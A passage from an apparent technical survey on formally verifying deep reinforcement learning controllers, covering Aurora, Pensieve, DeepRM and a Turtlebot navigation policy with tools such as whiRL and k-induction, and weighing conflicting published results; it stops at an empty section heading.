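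Invariant A concerns a clear link, where Aurora should never lower its rate but sometimes does. The search looks for a limit on how far it lowers the rate in one decision. The input ranges stay fixed, and the verifier decides whether the output can be at or below some negative number b. If it can, the search tries a more negative b, and if it cannot, a less negative one. Each query halves the remaining interval, until the search has found a b that the output cannot reach but would reach if b were slightly higher. (The published algorithm starts from minus infinity, which has no useful midpoint with 0, so in practice the search has to start from some finite guess.)

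A result of b = −2, for example, would mean that a single decision on a clear link never divides the sending rate by 1.05 or more. But the bound applies to each decision separately, and a rate that shrinks by a factor of 1.05 in every interval falls to about 1/130 of its starting value after 100 intervals.

Invariant B concerns heavy loss with low delay, where Aurora should slow down at once but sometimes doesn't. The user picks an upper limit P for the sending ratio, and a binary search finds the lowest limit L such that Aurora always slows down when all ten sending ratios are between L and P. Binary search works because raising L only removes histories, so the answer can change from SAT to UNSAT but never back.

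Suppose P = 100 and the agent fails to slow down only if its highest recent sending ratio is at least double its lowest. The search first tests 50.5, the midpoint between 1 and 100. No history between 50.5 and 100 contains a doubling, so the query is UNSAT. The query at the next midpoint, 25.75, is SAT. The search then continues upwards until its two bounds are less than 1 apart, and returns 50.5.

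Both searches took seconds, as expected when each query contains a single copy of the network and no transition relation. Although A and B are called invariants, they are bounds on single decisions, not inductive invariants. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, likewise describe invariants of this kind as the result of one-shot verification. Invariant B does imply that the rate falls at every step of a run as long as the delay stays low and the sending ratios stay between L and P. But it doesn't imply that the ratios will stay in that range after the rate changes.

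The bounds were more interesting for comparing agents. Amir and colleagues trained several Aurora agents on the same data until each had roughly the same average reward as the original. For some, invariant B depended only on the proportion between the two limits. These agents always slowed down when the highest sending ratio in their history was less than twice the lowest, so they coped with steady loss of any severity but could fail when loss was erratic. For others, the absolute level mattered. They always slowed down when every sending ratio was at or below some value M, but could fail once the ratios were allowed to go slightly above M.

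An engineer choosing between these agents by reward would have had no reason to prefer either kind, but on a link that steadily loses nearly all its packets, the first kind slows down and the second may not. Yang and colleagues later ran a similar search on Aurora with an upper limit of 100 and found a turning point of 50.11, almost exactly half the limit, so their agent seems to be of the first kind.

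### Can both results on the clear link be right?

Amir and colleagues say their proof covers property 2 "as formulated" in the earlier paper. They also write that the first whiRL had been unable to verify either of Aurora's two liveness properties, which is inconsistent with the earlier paper, since it had refuted one of them.

The two results cannot both hold for the same network and input ranges. The counterexample at k = 2 is a steady history, in which all ten intervals have identical statistics v and the output is not positive. Eleven copies of v therefore satisfy the k-induction query at k = 2, and a longer row of copies satisfies it at any other k, so the query cannot be UNSAT.

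The two papers may define a clear link differently. Eliyahu and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.01 for the two latency statistics, while the later paper uses a symbol, ε. A smaller ε would exclude some counterexamples, but it cannot explain the conflict. Property 1 had no violation at k = 2, so no steady clear-link history produces an output of exactly 0. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its inputs, so it cannot pass from negative to positive without being 0 somewhere in between. Since one steady clear-link history gives a negative output, all of them do. Together, the first paper's results therefore imply that its agent slows down on every perfectly steady clear link. This includes the perfect history, with a latency gradient of 0 and both ratios at 1, which counts as a clear link for every ε.

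The networks could also differ, and there is some evidence that they do. The second kind of agent in the invariant B experiment slowed down whenever all its sending ratios were between 1 and M. Taken literally, that range includes a constant ratio of 1, which means a link without loss, so these agents also slow down on a clear link and violate property 2. The property may well fail for some Aurora agents and hold for others with the same reward. Both papers would then be correct about their own network, though the later one would be wrong to present its result as settling the earlier question.

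The remaining explanation is that at least one of the queries contains a mistake. Yang and colleagues checked Aurora again with their own tool, Reinfier, which runs its queries on Marabou and other existing verifiers.

| Requirement | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear link: rate eventually changes | no violation up to k = 10 | no proof reported | proved |
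| 2. Clear link: rate eventually rises | violated at k = 2 | proved at k = 2 | violated |
| 4. Heavy loss: rate eventually falls | no violation up to k = 8 | proved at k = 5 | violated |

Yang and colleagues write that the whiRL researchers confirmed a mistake in their papers after hearing of these results, and they attribute it to an incorrect encoding of the property. Yang and colleagues' comparison uses whiRL's result for property 2 from the first paper, so it shows a disagreement only on property 4, and the confirmed mistake presumably concerns that property. This casts doubt on the 4.5-hour proof but does not explain what went wrong with property 2.

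Their own refutation of property 4 is not conclusive either. Their published liveness condition assumes that no state repeats and requires a good state somewhere in the sequence. A counterexample is a sequence of k different states without a decrease, which shows a delay but not an endless failure. At k = 1, it is only a violation of property 3, which everyone agrees Aurora violates. They also report the same turning point, 50.11, for slowing down at once and for slowing down eventually, as one would expect if the second query had covered only one state. Their result on property 2 is more solid. Because they also proved property 1, the continuity argument applies to their agent too.

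The horizons in the conference slides do not resolve the conflict. The slides list "eventual increase" with k = 2, but both the counterexample and the proof had that horizon. None of the four values of k listed is 5, the horizon of the published proof of property 4.

On this evidence, property 2 fails for the agent in the first paper, and it would be unwise to rely on either k-induction proof without rerunning it. This does not cast doubt on k-induction itself, whose soundness argument is only a few lines long. Amir and colleagues deposited their code and original experiments as *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), so others can check the proofs. For property 2, someone could evaluate the network from the proof once, on the perfect clear-link history. An output of 0 or below would refute the proof, while a positive output would mean that the two papers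 had verified different agents. Property 4 would take more work, because someone would have to check the encoding of the k = 5 query and then rerun it.

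## Pensieve, a learned video streamer

*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) introduced Pensieve, the video player that researchers studied with whiRL. Pensieve makes a limited number of decisions because every video ends, whereas Aurora may have to keep deciding for as long as a connection stays open. This difference affects which properties a verifier can check.

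### Choosing the next four seconds

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate looks better but makes the chunk larger and slower to download. The player fetches one chunk at a time and can't play it until the whole chunk has arrived. The buffer holds video that has arrived but not yet played. If it runs out, the picture freezes until the next chunk is complete, which is called rebuffering. An adaptive bitrate algorithm picks the bitrate of each chunk, aiming for high quality with few freezes or sudden changes in quality.

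The test video that Mao and colleagues used has 48 chunks of about four seconds, at 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 or 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). Before each choice, Pensieve's network receives 25 numbers:

- the bitrate of the last chunk
- the seconds of video in the buffer
- the throughput during each of the last eight downloads
- the time each of those downloads took
- the size of the next chunk at each of the six bitrates
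- the number of chunks left in the video

Pensieve learned in a simulator that replays recorded network speeds and gets through 100 hours of video in ten minutes. If the buffer holds b seconds and the next download takes τ seconds, the simulator updates the buffer to

$$b' = \max(b-\tau,\,0) + 4$$

In the simplest version of the reward, each chunk adds its bitrate in megabits per second, which is between 0.3 and 4.3. Each second of freezing subtracts 4.3, and each change of bitrate subtracts the size of the change.

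Pensieve outputs a probability for each bitrate, and the player picks the next bitrate at random using those probabilities. whiRL handles only deterministic policies, so Eliyahu and colleagues trained a version that always takes the bitrate with the highest output. They may also have had to restructure the network, since Marabou does not support the way Pensieve's first layer splits up its inputs, according to *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*. A proof that the deterministic version never picks a certain bitrate does not show that a randomized player would rarely pick it. A bitrate that is never the most likely can still have a probability just under one half, so a randomized player might pick it almost half the time.

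### A countdown that rules out cycles

The number of chunks left falls by one at every step, so no state can repeat. A search for loops would return UNSAT no matter how badly Pensieve behaved, so Eliyahu and colleagues used bounded liveness instead.

Pensieve's transition relation constrains the next state more than Aurora's does. The two histories shift by one place and the countdown drops by one, but the next state must also record the bitrate the policy has just chosen, both as the last bitrate and in the size of the newest chunk. The initial states are also more constrained, since the player has downloaded exactly one chunk, at 750 kbps, and the rest of the history is zero. The history gains one entry per step and is first full in the eighth state. Eliyahu and colleagues checked horizons from 2 to 8, so nearly all the states in their queries have a partly empty history.

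They wrote two requirements:

- **Property 1, good conditions.** The buffer holds at least four seconds and every past chunk took less than four seconds to download. Pensieve should not choose the lowest bitrate every time.
- **Property 2, poor conditions.** The buffer holds exactly four seconds and every past chunk took longer than that to download. Pensieve should not choose a bitrate above the lowest every time.

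The simulator's update rule justifies the fixed buffer in property 2. If b is 4 and τ is more than 4, the buffer empties during the download and then receives one new chunk, so b′ is 4 again.

### Whole videos at the lowest quality

Property 1 failed at every horizon k from 2 to 8. Each counterexample is a complete video of k + 1 chunks, lasting from 12 seconds at k = 2 to 36 seconds at k = 8. The first chunk has already arrived at the default bitrate, and Pensieve requests all the others at 300 kbps.

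As written, property 1 also covers cases in which 300 kbps is the right choice. A four-second chunk at that bitrate contains 1,200 kilobits. If it takes 3.9 seconds to download, the link carries only about 308 kbps, and requesting 750 kbps would soon freeze the video. However, Eliyahu and colleagues report that the inputs in their counterexamples showed that Pensieve could and should have chosen a higher bitrate.

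A more serious problem is that the transition relation, as described, does not connect the buffer to the download times. With one-second downloads, a real buffer would grow from 4 seconds to 7, 10 and 13, but the model also allows it to stay at 4, where caution makes more sense. Some of the counterexamples may therefore be spurious.

As with Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward is responsible, since Pensieve's reward penalizes rebuffering heavily. This is plausible. Choosing 4,300 kbps instead of 300 earns at most 4 extra points per chunk, but on a link that turns out to carry 500 kbps, the larger chunk takes about 34 seconds to arrive. With four seconds in the buffer, the picture freezes for about 30 seconds, for a penalty of about 130 points. For the last chunk of a video, the higher bitrate gains nothing, because the penalty for switching up exactly cancels the points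 for extra quality. Over ten training episodes, Pensieve also learned very early to satisfy the property that held, which fits their explanation.

Unfamiliar inputs could be another cause. In a 48-chunk video, the history is full long before the countdown reaches eight, but at the start of a nine-chunk video, the countdown is already that low while the history is almost empty. If Pensieve was trained only on the longer video, it never received this combination of inputs, and a different reward would not necessarily fix the problem.

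### What held under poor conditions

whiRL found no violation of property 2 at any horizon from 2 to 8. The queries took from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8.

An UNSAT answer at horizon k means that, if conditions stay poor, Pensieve chooses the lowest bitrate at least once in its first k decisions. This guarantee gets weaker as k grows. Choosing the lowest bitrate once in two decisions is a reasonable standard, but once in eight would allow a lot of freezing. Any run of eight states begins with a run of two, so an UNSAT answer at k = 2 would normally imply UNSAT at every larger horizon. The longer queries add information only if each one describes a video of a different length, with the countdown set to match. The counterexamples to property 1 suggest that Eliyahu and colleagues set them up this way.

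### Two inputs that determine each other

Pensieve's throughputs and download times are not independent. If a chunk of size s takes τ seconds to download, its throughput c satisfies

$$c\,\tau = s$$

The equation multiplies two unknowns, which most verifiers of the time could not handle. Without the equation, the verifier could return spurious counterexamples that combine a very high throughput with a very slow download of a small chunk. So Eliyahu and colleagues fixed one of the two quantities in each query. With τ fixed at 5, for example, the equation becomes c = s/5, which is linear. Their results therefore cover fewer situations than the wording of the two properties suggests. They advise designers who want to verify a network later to avoid giving it redundant inputs like these.

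### The k-induction proof and its assumptions

Amir and colleagues revisited property 2 with whiRL 2.0 and reported that k-induction proves it at k = 1 in about 20 minutes, under assumptions they call realistic. At k = 1 the check covers a single decision, so the proof applies only when the inputs meet its conditions.

The conditions, listed in an appendix, are narrow. All eight download times share one value, which the queries vary from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. This gives 111 values, or about 11 seconds of solving for each if 20 minutes is the total. The shared download time determines each throughput. The buffer is fixed at four seconds and the last bitrate at 750 kbps, and the six chunk sizes are constants. Only the countdown varies within a query, so the proof covers 111 line segments in a 25-dimensional space.

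The later proof's conclusion is also weaker than the original requirement. Eliyahu and colleagues counted any bitrate above the lowest as a bad choice, but the later proof only shows that 4,300 kbps is not the policy's most likely choice. A policy that chose 2,850 kbps would meet this weaker condition, even though a chunk at that bitrate takes about 15 seconds to download over a 750 kbps link.

| | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues |
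|---|---|---|
| Method | BMC, k = 2 to 8 | k-induction, k = 1 |
| Past downloads in the history | one at first, eight by the eighth state | always eight |
| Download times | longer than 4 seconds | 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, all equal |
| Last bitrate | 750 kbps, then whatever Pensieve chose | always 750 kbps |
| What the proof rules out | a bitrate above the lowest at every step | the top bitrate at any one step |

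Download times of 4 to 15 seconds are realistic for a poor link, but eight equal ones in a row are not, because the speed of a real connection fluctuates. The proof doesn't cover a phone on a train whose downloads take 5, 12, 6 and 9 seconds, or a link that has just deteriorated, with six downloads of two seconds followed by two of ten. A player is most likely to request too much just after a link deteriorates. The proof also doesn't cover the first seven decisions of every video, because the history still contains zeros.

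The proof also does not carry over from one step to the next. If Pensieve reacts to the slow link by dropping to 300 kbps, as it should, the last bitrate in the next state is 300 instead of 750, which the proof does not cover.

A less restrictive encoding seems possible, because the throughput of a chunk of known size is a smooth function of its download time, and straight lines can bound that function above and below over a short range. For example, a 750 kbps chunk that takes between 4 and 5 seconds to download has a throughput between 750 and 600 kbps. The line between those endpoints is never more than 9 kbps above the true curve, and a tangent can bound the curve from below. With such bounds, all eight download times could vary separately over continuous ranges, and an UNSAT answer would still be sound. But the queries would be much harder, because the verifier would have many more ReLU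 phases to check.

### Single decisions under integer programming

*Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, 2021) examines single decisions rather than sequences, and checks more varied properties of them. Current benchmarks for such networks are similar. Ladner and colleagues list five learned bitrate networks in the 2026 competition, with requirements that bound prediction error or compare the outputs for two inputs.

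Dethise and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming to analyze the trained network that Pensieve's designers supplied. In this method, all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. They gave each ReLU a 0-or-1 variable that selects its active or inactive phase, and a general-purpose solver searched over the combinations. The network's last layer turns scores into probabilities with softmax, which is nonlinear but preserves the order of the scores, so they could leave it out and compare the scores directly.

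One experiment measured how far the inputs have to move before Pensieve's preferred bitrate changes. The experiment used two starting situations, an artificial one with constant throughput and a recorded one in which Pensieve gave several bitrates a high probability. The preferred bitrate changed once every input could shift by about 8% of its range in the artificial situation and about 4% in the recorded one.

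Another experiment let one group of inputs take arbitrary values and kept the rest fixed, as if a measurement had failed. Arbitrary throughputs could change Pensieve's choice in both situations. The experiment did not link throughput to download time, but this matters little here because a faulty measurement need not be consistent with the others. Arbitrary values for the six chunk sizes never changed the choice in either situation. Pensieve would have made the same request even if the next chunk at 750 kbps had been as large as the one at 4,300 kbps, although a chunk's size determines how long it takes to download.

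Their best-known question came from earlier researchers, who had noticed in recorded sessions that Pensieve hardly ever streams at 1,200 kbps. Dethise and colleagues first set up ideal conditions for that bitrate, with a steady throughput of 1,200 kbps, the same bitrate for the previous chunk and a medium buffer. The solver proved that 1,200 kbps is never the likeliest choice there. They then removed conditions one by one and found that a single one was enough: the last four throughputs equal 1,200 kbps. The other 21 inputs can have any value. (The paper's introduction claims the result for all inputs, which goes further than this proof.)

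Four measurements of exactly 1,200 kbps are about as unlikely as eight equal download times. But the other inputs are unconstrained, so the result holds at any point in a video, whatever Pensieve chose before and whatever the state of the buffer or the countdown. The original player still streams at 1,200 kbps sometimes, because it draws its choice at random. If it always took the highest output, as whiRL requires, it would never use that bitrate under these conditions.

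## DeepRM, a learned job scheduler

DeepRM decides when jobs waiting for a shared computer cluster may start. In *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) trained it in simulation to find out whether a system could learn to allocate resources without handwritten rules. Two of them helped design Pensieve a year later. Each verification query for DeepRM covers a single decision, so it runs quickly, but one result reveals more about the policy than the longer searches did for Aurora or Pensieve.

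### A schedule as a picture

Each job needs a fixed amount of CPU and memory for a fixed number of time steps, all known when the job arrives. Once started, a job runs without interruption. DeepRM is trained to keep the average slowdown low. A job's slowdown is the time from its arrival to its completion, divided by its running time. A one-step job that waits 20 steps has a slowdown of 21, while a 20-step job that waits one step has a slowdown of 1.05. In every time step, each unfinished job with running time T subtracts 1/T from the reward, so the total subtracted over a whole run is the sum of the slowdowns.

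The network receives the state as a set of images. One image per resource shows the bookings for the next 20 time steps, with a row for each step and a column for each of the resource's ten units. The color of a used cell identifies the job occupying it. More images of the same size show what the first few jobs in the queue need, and a backlog counts the jobs behind them. The original DeepRM had ten places in the queue, but the whiRL studies used a version with five. This version has 2,400 inputs plus the backlog, compared with Aurora's 30, but the hidden layer has only 20 units, so there are at most about a million combinations of ReLU phases.

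DeepRM has one output for each place in the queue and one for waiting. After it schedules a job, it chooses again without advancing the clock, so it can start several jobs in the same time step. The clock advances only when DeepRM waits or picks a job that does not fit. A horizon of k therefore covers k decisions, which may all fall within one time step.

It can make sense for a scheduler to delay a job even when the cluster has room for it. Mao and colleagues found that DeepRM did this in 23.4% of time steps when jobs arrived at 110% of the cluster's capacity. Almost all the delayed jobs were long, and delaying them left space for short jobs that had yet to arrive. At 130% load, DeepRM's average slowdown was 2.81, compared with 4.59 for the best handwritten scheduler they tested.

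### Four requirements

Eliyahu and colleagues trained a deterministic version that takes the action with the highest output. They considered two kinds of job. A small job needs one unit of CPU and one of memory for one time step, and a large job needs all ten units of both for 20 steps. They wrote four safety properties:

- **Property 1.** If half the CPU and memory is in use and five small jobs are waiting, DeepRM should not wait.
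- **Property 2.** If the cluster is empty and one large job is waiting, DeepRM should not wait.
- **Property 3.** If the cluster is full and five small jobs are waiting, DeepRM should wait.
- **Property 4.** If the cluster is full and five large jobs are waiting, DeepRM should wait.

whiRL proved one property and found counterexamples to the other three, all at k = 1 and in several seconds each. Speed is no surprise here. Kazak and colleagues, who had checked the same four requirements with Verily in 2019, point out that each query fixes most of the inputs.

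It is less clear which property whiRL proved. Eliyahu and colleagues call it property 1 but describe property 2, the one about a single large job on an empty cluster. The 2019 study, which used the network released by DeepRM's designers, did prove the property about the large job. In their follow-up paper, Amir and colleagues restated the requirements as three properties. The first has an empty cluster and a queue full of small jobs, which mixes the conditions of properties 1 and 2, and they report that the first whiRL had proved it. The other two match properties 3 and 4, and none covers the single large job.

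The requirements are also open to question. Property 1 is hard to dispute, since the five small jobs would fit into the free half of the cluster and finish one step later. Property 2 is more doubtful, because a large job would occupy the whole cluster for 20 steps, and a scheduler might reasonably delay it when short jobs are likely to arrive. Both kinds of job also differ from those in the workload that Mao and colleagues describe, where jobs last at most 15 steps and their main resource demand is between a quarter and half of the cluster. If the verified version was trained on similar jobs, its training included neither kind.

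Colors only tell jobs apart, so many different inputs can describe the same half-used CPU. Kazak and colleagues let the color values vary within bounds and found that changing only these values could lead the network to a bad decision. Some of these color patterns may not correspond to any real schedule, in which case the counterexamples would be spurious.

### Freeing an input

One way to deal with inputs that should not matter is to let them take any value. Amir and colleagues added this to whiRL 2.0 as input abstraction. The user marks some input fields, and the tool removes the property's conditions on them, leaving only their full range. If u stands for the marked fields and q for the rest, the query changes from

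$$\exists u,q.\;\; u\in U\;\wedge\;P(q)\;\wedge\;Q(N(u,q))$$

to

$$\exists u,q.\;\; u\in[0,1]^n\;\wedge\;P(q)\;\wedge\;Q(N(u,q))$$

where U is the set of values the original property allowed. As with a loose transition relation, an UNSAT answer to the second query carries over to the first, while a SAT answer may be spurious. UNSAT also proves a stronger property than the original, because it holds for all values of u. If the counterexample is spurious, whiRL 2.0 goes back to the original query.

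Suppose a simple scheduler gives waiting a score of u, the fraction of the cluster in use, and gives scheduling a score of q/4, where q is the number of queued jobs. It should not wait when u is 0.5. With five queued jobs, scheduling scores 1.25, which is more than u can ever be. The scheduler therefore never waits, however full the cluster is, and the query stays UNSAT when u is free. With three queued jobs, scheduling scores 0.75. The requirement still holds at u = 0.5, but the freed query has a solution at u = 0.9, which is irrelevant to the original question.

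The same method can show which inputs a decision depends on. Amir and colleagues give the example of an Aurora property that still holds after the user frees the five oldest intervals in its history, so only the five most recent would matter for that property. Finding these inputs takes many closely related queries, and a verifier that starts each one from scratch repeats a lot of work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes an addition to Marabou that records combinations of ReLU phases it has found to be impossible. These remain impossible when a later query is stricter, so the verifier could reuse them when it returns from a freed query to the original, stricter one.

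### Job 2 against waiting

For DeepRM, Amir and colleagues freed all the inputs that describe CPU and memory use. They filled the queue with five identical jobs, either all small or all large, and compared just two of the six outputs. Let y₂ be the output for scheduling the job in the second place and y_w the output for waiting. The query is whether waiting can ever do at least as well:

$$\exists x.\;\; x \text{ has five identical jobs}\;\wedge\; y_2(x)\le y_w(x)$$

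The answer was UNSAT, again within seconds. At any level of resource use, the policy prefers scheduling job 2 to waiting.

Most of the earlier results follow from this inequality. Property 1 can be violated only if the output for waiting is the highest. Since y₂ is always higher, property 1 holds, as does the restated version with an empty cluster. Properties 3 and 4 require the output for waiting to be the highest when the cluster is full, so they fail in every state they cover. Amir and colleagues confirmed this by proving the opposite of both properties.

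With five identical jobs, the inequality proves that DeepRM never waits. It does not prove that DeepRM picks job 2, because job 4 could have a higher output, although Amir and colleagues describe the policy as biased toward job 2. The choice hardly matters, since the jobs are identical. As with Pensieve, the result is weaker for a version that draws its action at random.

The proof also helps with the question of which property the first whiRL had proved.

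| Requirement | Kazak and colleagues | Eliyahu and colleagues | Consequence of the proof by Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Half full, five small jobs: do not wait | violated | proved, according to its number | holds |
| 2. Empty, one large job: do not wait | proved | proved, according to its description | not covered |
| 3. Full, five small jobs: wait | violated | violated | fails in every state |
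| 4. Full, five large jobs: wait | violated | violated | fails in every state |

If the two whiRL papers verified the same network, property 1 holds for it. In that case, the number in the first paper is right and the description is wrong, perhaps carried over from the 2019 study. The network released in 2019 violates property 1, so it would have to be a different one.

The proof shows that every state covered by properties 3 and 4 is a violation, so the policy will break the requirement the first time a real cluster is full with five such jobs in the queue. With only three counterexamples, a designer would not know whether they were rare accidents, perhaps caused by odd colors, or whether the cluster could ever reach those exact states. Because the policy's preference is so general, adding a few counterexamples to the training data would be a poor response.

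A longer horizon would have added nothing either, because each bad state is already bad at k = 1. The proof applies to runs of any length without needing a transition relation. The policy will not wait while the queue contains five small jobs or five large ones, regardless of how jobs finish and new ones arrive.

### Whether the preference does harm

Amir and colleagues attribute the bias to a suboptimal policy, but the rules of the original simulator suggest a milder explanation. When DeepRM picks a job, the simulator books it for the earliest time at which it fits. If the job does not fit anywhere in the next 20 steps, time moves on by one step, as if DeepRM had waited.

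A large job takes up the entire 20-step schedule, so it fits only if the cluster has no bookings. In every state that property 4 covers, picking a large job therefore has the same effect as waiting. Under property 3, picking a small job also has the same effect as waiting if the cluster is full for all 20 steps. If there is a gap later on, the simulator books the small job into it, so picking the job is sensible. Training gives the network no reason to prefer waiting to picking a job that cannot fit, because both lead to the same next state and reward.

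The preference seems right even on an empty cluster when five large jobs fill the queue. Holding them back would not help a short job that arrives later, because that job would join the backlog and DeepRM could not schedule it until a large job left the queue.

The violations could still cause trouble outside the simulator, where a cluster manager that executed "schedule job 2" as given might start a job on a full machine and crash or slow down the others. The simulator's rule for jobs that do not fit prevents this, and an engineer who deployed the network would have to build the same safeguard again. The transition relation that Eliyahu and colleagues describe has no case for jobs that do not fit. This makes no difference at k = 1, where no transition takes place, but a longer query would need that case.

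### What a longer query could check

For a scheduler, the natural multi-step requirement is that no job waits forever. DeepRM might violate this requirement because it holds back long jobs in favor of short ones, so a steady supply of short jobs could keep a long one waiting indefinitely. The proof about identical jobs does not cover this case, because the queue would contain jobs of different sizes.

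Kazak and colleagues suggest checking that DeepRM schedules jobs within a set number of time steps, and note that the state would then also have to record the time since a job was last scheduled. Neither they nor the whiRL researchers report such a check. One obstacle is that ten small jobs can start on an empty cluster before the clock moves, so a query covering ten decisions might not span even one time step. Another is that the transition relation would have to describe how bookings shift, jobs finish and new ones arrive across thousands of inputs. The number of ReLUs would be less of an obstacle, at least at first, because ten copies of DeepRM's network have 200 hidden units, fewer than the 240 in the Aurora query at k = 5.

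DeepRM does not model dependencies between the tasks within a job, though real jobs often have them. *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) covers schedulers built on graph neural networks, which take a graph as input and can represent these dependencies directly.

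## Collisions and loops in a robot that navigates without a map

A robot that turns on the spot is much easier to model over many steps than DeepRM's cluster, because geometry determines almost everything its sensors will measure after the turn. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues used this predictability to search for cases where the robot keeps turning forever, in queries with up to 12 copies of the network. They also searched for collisions, and used the results to choose among 780 trained policies.

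The robot is a Turtlebot, a small wheeled platform popular in research. Its task is mapless navigation: reaching a target in an unfamiliar arena using only local measurements. The policy has nine inputs. Seven are lidar readings, the distances that a laser scanner measures to the nearest obstacle in seven directions, 30 degrees apart, from far left to far right. The other two are the angle and distance to the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and three outputs, one for each action: move a step forward, turn 30 degrees left, or turn 30 degrees right. The robot takes the action with the highest output.

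### One network call for a collision

The robot stays in place when it turns, so every collision results from a single decision to move forward when an obstacle is less than a step away. The robot may meet any arrangement of obstacles, so every combination of readings counts as a possible state. Checking one network call therefore covers runs of every length, as with Aurora's safety properties.

This works because the robot can always turn instead. A car at speed is different because, several steps before the impact, it may already be too late to brake.

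Let l₁ to l₇ be the lidar readings from left to right, so that l₄ points straight ahead, and let θ and d be the angle and distance to the target. The query for a forward collision is

$$\exists\, l,\theta,d.\;\; l_4\le c\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i\neq 4} l_i\ge s\;\wedge\; d\ge d_0\;\wedge\; y_F>y_L\;\wedge\; y_F>y_R$$

Here c is a distance so short that the robot hits the obstacle if it takes one step forward, s is enough room for the robot to turn away safely, and d₀ ensures that the robot has not yet arrived. The three outputs are y_F, y_L and y_R. For a left collision, the close obstacle is at l₃ instead, 30 degrees to the left, and for a right collision it is at l₅. The robot's body is wide enough to hit an obstacle this close on either side. Amir, Corsi and colleagues derived the limits from the dimensions of the robot and its scanner.

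The condition on s makes every counterexample a clear mistake, because the robot had a safe alternative. It also narrows what an UNSAT answer proves, because the three queries don't cover a corner that shortens several readings at once or an obstacle that no beam hits. At 20 centimeters, neighboring beams are about 10 centimeters apart, so a table leg fits easily between them. The queries also count a violation only if it exceeds a small margin, so a policy that narrowly prefers the wrong action can still pass.

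### How a turn shifts the readings

The natural liveness property is that the robot eventually reaches its target. This is hard to specify without a map, because the target might be behind a closed wall, and because a forward step changes all seven readings by amounts that depend on the shape of the surroundings. Amir, Corsi and colleagues settled for the weaker requirement that the robot never gets stuck turning on the spot.

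They made this easier to check by choosing a beam spacing equal to the turning angle. If the robot turns right by 30 degrees, an obstacle that was straight ahead is now 30 degrees to the left, at the same distance. All the readings shift by one place:

$$(l_1,l_2,\dots,l_7)\;\xrightarrow{\text{right}}\;(l_2,\dots,l_7,l_8), \qquad (l_1,l_2,\dots,l_7)\;\xrightarrow{\text{left}}\;(l_0,l_1,\dots,l_6)$$

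The new reading, l₈ or l₀, is unconstrained because the robot had no beam in that direction before. The angle to the target changes by 30 degrees and the distance stays the same. The readings shift as in Aurora's sliding window, but around a circle instead of along a history.

### Alternating loops and full cycles

In an *alternating loop*, the robot turns left, then right, then left again, and so on forever. The query needs two copies of the network:

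$$\exists\, l_0,\dots,l_7,\theta,d.\;\; N(l_1,\dots,l_7,\theta,d)=\text{left}\;\wedge\; N(l_0,\dots,l_6,\theta',d)=\text{right}$$

where θ′ is the target's angle after the left turn. In the first state the robot turns left, which brings l₀ into view and drops l₇. In the second state it turns right and faces its original direction. By the shifting rule alone, the last reading would now be free again, but if nothing in the arena has moved, it must equal l₇. The third state is therefore identical to the first. The policy is deterministic, so it turns left again, and the same two states repeat forever. (The paper gives k = 2 for this loop, leaving out the repeated state.)

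A box standing between the robot and its target could cause such a loop. When the robot faces the box, the policy turns it left to avoid the box. The way ahead is now clear, but the target is to the right, so the policy turns the robot right and it faces the box again.

In a *full cycle*, the robot turns in the same direction until it has gone all the way round, which takes 360/30 = 12 turns. Let r₀ to r₁₁ be the distances to the nearest obstacles in the 12 directions around the robot, numbered clockwise. When the robot faces direction j, its seven beams measure rⱼ₋₃ to rⱼ₊₃. The query for a right cycle is

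$$\exists\, r_0,\dots,r_{11},\theta_0,d.\;\;\bigwedge_{j=0}^{11} N(r_{j-3},\dots,r_{j+3},\theta_j,d)=\text{right}$$

The indices wrap around after 11, and θⱼ is the target's angle when the robot faces direction j. A left cycle goes through the same 12 states in the opposite order, so its query differs only in the required action. The query contains 12 copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in all, but only 14 unknowns instead of the 108 that 12 unrelated states would have.

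All the loop queries also require that the target is still some distance away and that the robot has a way out. The second condition is needed because turning is the best action for a robot with obstacles on every side.

These patterns cover every way the robot can turn on the spot forever when nothing else in the arena moves. If it always turns in the same direction, it completes a full cycle. If it changes direction, say from left to right, the right turn returns it to a state where it has already turned left, so it turns left again and enters an alternating loop. A more complicated pattern such as left, left, right, right is impossible because the policy would have to choose different actions in the same state.

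UNSAT answers to all three queries rule out loops. Because a stationary robot has only 12 states to go through, they also prove that it can turn at most 11 times in a row before it moves forward, unless it has arrived or has no way out. This is a bounded-liveness guarantee, which the search for cycles in Aurora did not give.

The counterexamples are also less likely to be spurious than Aurora's. Any combination of 12 distance readings is physically possible, because someone could place a narrow post at each distance. Sensor noise means a real robot never returns to exactly the same state, but it can still be stuck in a loop. If the network scores each turn in the loop well above the other actions, the robot will make the same turns despite small errors in the readings.

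### Getting stuck while moving

None of these queries detects a robot that keeps circling the same block, or one that leaves a dead end and then heads straight back in. A verifier could unroll forward moves too, leaving all seven readings unconstrained after each step. But the model would then allow walls to appear and vanish between steps, so most of the loops the verifier found would probably be spurious.

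Getting stuck while moving is a common failure, usually caused by a local minimum, a place where the robot has to move away from the target before it can get closer. In *Local-Minimum Escaper*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested navigation methods on 100 difficult simulated maps. A recent learned policy that uses no map reached the target in 71% of runs, collided in 8% and ran out of time in 21%. In tests with a real wheeled robot, the same policy got trapped in all four fixed obstacle layouts. The winner of a 2025 navigation competition, which is not a learned policy, circled endlessly in front of a dense group of obstacles on one simulated map.

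Gu and colleagues dealt with this by adding a handwritten program that picks intermediate targets around the obstacle. With this program, the learned policy ran out of time in only 4.5% of simulated runs. A Turtlebot policy could still need such a program even if it passed all the loop queries.

### The results for 780 policies

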